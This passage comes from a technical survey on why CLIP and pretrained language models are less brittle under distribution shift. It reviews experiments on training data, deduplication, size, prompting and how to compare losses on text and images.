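The thesis also tested a method that penalises a model for giving different outputs to different phrasings of the same example. The method measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as AugMix does for altered pictures. It made outputs more consistent on data like the training data, but not on other data. Another method, which pushes the model's internal vectors for equivalent phrasings closer together, had the same limitation. Sadrieh therefore recommends training on several phrasings when average accuracy is the goal, and adding Prompt-TIES or Prompt-DARE when stable answers to individual questions matter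 and developers have the resources to update the whole model.

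## What makes newer image and language models less brittle

CLIP and the newer language models learned from more varied data than earlier systems, and many of them are larger. They also have different training objectives, and users can give them a new task in a prompt instead of retraining them. Any of these differences might explain why they lose less accuracy when the form of the input changes. Some studies separate the causes by changing one at a time. The most useful of these studies compare effective robustness rather than accuracy alone.

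### CLIP's pictures and its captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on both new pictures and captions, so either could be responsible for its robustness. Fang and colleagues tested them separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. This text contained the class name for 94% of the pictures. They then trained one network with CLIP's loss, using this text as captions, and another with the same image encoder on the ordinary labels. On most natural shifts, the two models fell on roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

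In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the varied pictures and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet networks. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture. They then labeled 1.7 million of the pictures by searching the captions for names of ImageNet classes, and trained the network to predict the labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

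The prompts and the loss function also made little difference. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, some raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses related to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's varied training pictures made it robust and that the captions helped only indirectly. The captions let OpenAI train on a wide range of web pictures without paying people to label them.

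### Removing test-like pictures from the training set

Web pictures might help simply because they include the test pictures or very similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, one version of the LAION collection, had near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch test pictures. ImageNet's own training set had near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

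To measure how much similar training pictures help, researchers trained a CLIP model on about 200 million LAION pictures plus ImageNet's training set, and it classified 50.21% of the test sketches correctly. They then removed the 8.3 million LAION pictures that were more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet was. A new model trained on the rest scored 44.78% on the sketches. Based on the trend across ImageNet networks, one with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures would score only about 14%.

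Close matches therefore explain only a small part of the gain. But the researchers had left many less similar sketches in the training set, so the model could still learn what sketches look like in general.

A later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the whole style from the training pictures. The researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and flat graphics) or ambiguous, and used the labels to build classifiers to sort the rest of the LAION pictures. After the 2023 study removed close matches to all six of its test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were still renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models on different mixtures of 57 million pictures, and removed stray natural images and renditions from the test sets.

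| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained only on natural images was the most accurate of the three on natural images but less than half as accurate as the others on renditions. By comparison, removing only the close matches had reduced accuracy on sketches by about a tenth. Training on more photographs did not solve the problem. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, models trained on natural images were only about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random web pictures.

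Even 17.81% may be slightly too high, because the sorting was imperfect. The researchers set their classifier so that 98% of the pictures it accepted as natural in a validation set were natural. At that rate, over a million of the 57 million pictures would not be natural. But the models did learn something about renditions from photographs, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

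### Pretrained language models

In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) trained parsers on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on other text. They wanted to know whether neural parsers, which have very many weights, had adapted too closely to news, and whether pretraining helped more on unfamiliar text than on news. The table gives F-scores for BLLIP, an older parser without a neural network, and In-Order, a neural one.

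| Parser | News | Brown corpus (mostly fiction) | Web text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLLIP | 91.48% | 85.89% | 79.91% | 79.63% |
| In-Order | 91.47% | 85.60% | 79.07% | 80.31% |
| In-Order with BERT | 95.71% | 93.53% | 89.27% | 87.75% |
| Share of In-Order's error that BERT removed | 49.7% | 55.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% |

The non-neural parser BLLIP and the neural parser In-Order were equally accurate on news and lost similar amounts of accuracy elsewhere, so using neural networks neither caused nor prevented the drop. Adding BERT to In-Order removed about half of its error on both news and web text. Fried and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps in general but usually doesn't help more on unfamiliar text.

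Whether BERT made the parser less brittle depends on the measure. With BERT, the drop from news to web text shrank from 12.4 points to 6.4. But with or without it, the parser's error was about two and a half times as large on web text as on news. Effective robustness suggests a small gain. On the probit scale, a line through the four parsers tested without pretraining predicts an F-score of about 87% on web text for a parser as good on news as the one with BERT, which actually scored 89%. This estimate is rough because it extends the line well beyond the best of those four parsers.

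The differences between the columns may reflect BERT's training text. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and it removed the most error on the Brown corpus and the least on biomedical text. In Chinese, it removed 49.9% of the error on the standard news test but only 25.3% on broadcast conversations. The researchers also note that they retrained BERT on the news treebank along with the parser, which may have reduced its benefit on other kinds of text.

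Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion, partly because they compared how much scores dropped. When they changed the source of the sentences in a test of semantic similarity, an older recurrent network's score fell by more than 35%, while the score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, rose slightly. They also trained BERT to judge entailment on the telephone conversations in MNLI. It got 81.4% right on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

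HANS showed that BERT trained on MNLI relied on word overlap, so its steady accuracy across these sources doesn't mean it had learned the intended rule. Word overlap probably predicts entailment about as well in letters as in telephone calls, so moving between them would not expose the shortcut.

The amount of pretraining text does not explain the advantage of pretrained models. BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, learned from about 840 billion. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that its larger and more varied training text was one of the main differences. But the two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the CLIP experiments, which changed only the pictures.

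Pretraining does not always make a model more robust. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when exposed to noisy data.

### Size and training objective

Larger models are usually more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar input, so size is useful even if it doesn't improve effective robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT did not have smaller drops in accuracy on unfamiliar input. They contrast this with image networks, where earlier studies had found smaller drops in larger models. But a smaller drop may only reflect higher accuracy. Fang and colleagues note that OpenAI's tests had already shown that the size of CLIP models did not affect their effective robustness.

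Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. Among versions of BERT and GPT-2 fine-tuned for question answering, size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. Peters and Martins also found that one large multilingual translation model was almost as fragile to typos as the small ones.

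Researchers have tested the training objective more thoroughly for images than for language. The experiments with CLIP compared several objectives on the same pictures, but BERT and GloVe differ in data and design as well as objective. Cui, Yang and Zhang (2021) made a narrower comparison in *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing*. They added two terms to the loss of a parser built on BERT, which reward it for predicting which phrases occur together. Its F-score on news rose from 95.72% to 95.92%, and it matched or beat the original parser on five other kinds of text. The change affected only the parser's training, though, so it doesn't show how much BERT's pretraining objective matters.

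### Examples in the prompt

Developers can adapt a language model to a task without changing its weights. They can put a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or give none (zero-shot use). Awadalla and colleagues compared both methods with fine-tuning on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested the models on 15 other collections, including questions about Reddit posts, Amazon reviews and medical articles.

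Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend whatever their architecture. Two training methods meant to improve robustness made no noticeable difference, and neither did updating only a small share of the weights. Zero-shot and in-context models had higher effective robustness. The best fine-tuned model scored over ten points more on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two scored about the same on the other collections. As the researchers increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, accuracy on SQuAD rose and effective robustness fell. CLIP had shown the same pattern when OpenAI fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's labels.

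This doesn't necessarily mean that a model with examples in its prompt adapts to a new form. Fine-tuning may teach a model the conventions of one collection, such as how long an answer should be, which raises its score there and not elsewhere. A zero-shot model hasn't learned these conventions, so its score would drop less when the questions come from another source. The advantage of prompting also varied between collections. On trivia questions with text from web searches, only the two largest models kept it.

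### General tolerance or fewer unfamiliar forms

Varied training data could make a model robust in two ways. It might teach the model to ignore form in general, in which case the model should also handle forms absent from the data. Or it might only make more forms familiar, in which case the advantage should disappear on a new form.

For images, most of the evidence supports the second explanation. CLIP lost most of its effective robustness on renditions when its training set contained none, even though it had learned from 57 million varied photographs. Newer models also struggled with the artificial distortions in LAION-C, which fits this explanation. But a training set doesn't seem to need a close match for every test picture, since CLIP lost little accuracy when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only the close matches.

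CLIP may be able to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave this open, and their experiment can't settle it because the training set may still have contained sketches of dogs that looked different enough from the test pictures not to be removed.

A similar test for language would be to remove every example of one form from the pretraining text and train the model again. Petrov and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2010. They removed all the questions from their parser's training set, and it became much less accurate on questions. That parser had no pretraining, so a large language model might do better. GPT-4 can restore sentences in which the letters of every word are scrambled. Such text must be rare, so this is some evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar forms more generally, but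 outsiders can't check how much scrambled text was in its training data.

### Why losses on text and images cannot be ranked

The 24.6 points of LAS that a parser lost on questions aren't directly comparable to the 20.2 points of accuracy that an image network lost on new backgrounds, because LAS gives credit for each word, while accuracy counts one label per image. COMET scores are estimates from a neural network, so a point of COMET isn't a percentage of anything.

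The choice of measure matters even for a single parser. Fried and colleagues also counted how many sentences In-Order with BERT parsed without mistakes.

| In-Order with BERT | News | Web text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 95.71% | 89.27% | 87.75% |
| Sentences with no mistakes | 57.05% | 43.98% | 18.03% |

Moving from news to biomedical text lowered the F-score by 8.0 points, slightly more than the 6.4-point drop for web text. But it lowered the share of perfect sentences by 39.0 points, three times the 13.1-point drop for web text.

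A fair comparison between text and images needs the same content and the same way of scoring in both. It also needs changes of similar severity, and there is no obvious way to decide what rotation of a photograph is as severe as a typo in every tenth word. Human scores can help. If people's accuracy falls from $H$ to $H'$ when the form changes, and a model's falls from $M$ to $M'$, the model's excess loss is

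$$(M - M') - (H - H')$$

Suppose blurring pictures lowers a model's score by 15 points and people's by 14, while typos lower the model's score by 10 points and people's by two. Blur causes the larger drop, but the model is more brittle to typos because its excess loss is eight points for typos and only one for blur. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that the human drop on the remade ImageNet test set is close to zero, so nearly all of a network's loss there is excess loss.

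A comparison of models must also cover many different shifts. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 image networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. For some pairs, accuracy on the shifted data rose steadily with accuracy on the familiar data, while for others the two were almost unrelated. They warn that earlier conclusions often hold for only some datasets. Unlike Teney and colleagues, they never found that better accuracy on familiar data systematically meant worse accuracy under shift.

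### The same content as text and as a picture

The most closely matched comparison gives one model the same content as an image and as text. The benchmark *SEAM* (2025) does this with subjects that already have a standard notation in each form, including chess, chemistry, music and graphs. A chess position can be a picture of the board or a line of text, and a molecule can be a diagram or a string of symbols.

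*TokenSwap* (2026) replaces some of the words in a question with pictures of what they mean. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by around 20 points with more. Adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the longer input alone did not cause the drop. The pictures may not match the words' meaning exactly, because a picture of a spaniel could stand for "spaniel", "dog" or "pet".

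A picture of the text itself avoids this problem, but models often do worse with text in this form, including on mathematics and coding, according to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026). Misreading doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed passages from pictures almost perfectly, scoring at least 99.5 out of 100 for overlap with the original, but it still used them differently from the same passages given as ordinary text.

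A little extra training can remove the gap. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, researchers recorded a model's reasoning on the text version of each problem, then trained the model to produce the same reasoning from the picture. Its accuracy on pictures then matched or exceeded its accuracy on text. The model could evidently already reason through the problems but had not learned to do so from pictures, much as image networks with good features needed only a new last layer.

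The size of the gap also depends on how the text looks. For one strong model in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), the gap was 3.1 points overall, 7.7 points for small 9-point type and 9.2 points for lettering that imitates brush strokes. With larger type or standard fonts, the gap almost disappeared, and the model sometimes did slightly better with the picture. People can read standard print easily in either form, so any loss there would be a fault in the model. Small type and brush lettering are harder for people too, so only human scores on the same pictures could show how much of the larger losses comes from brittleness.
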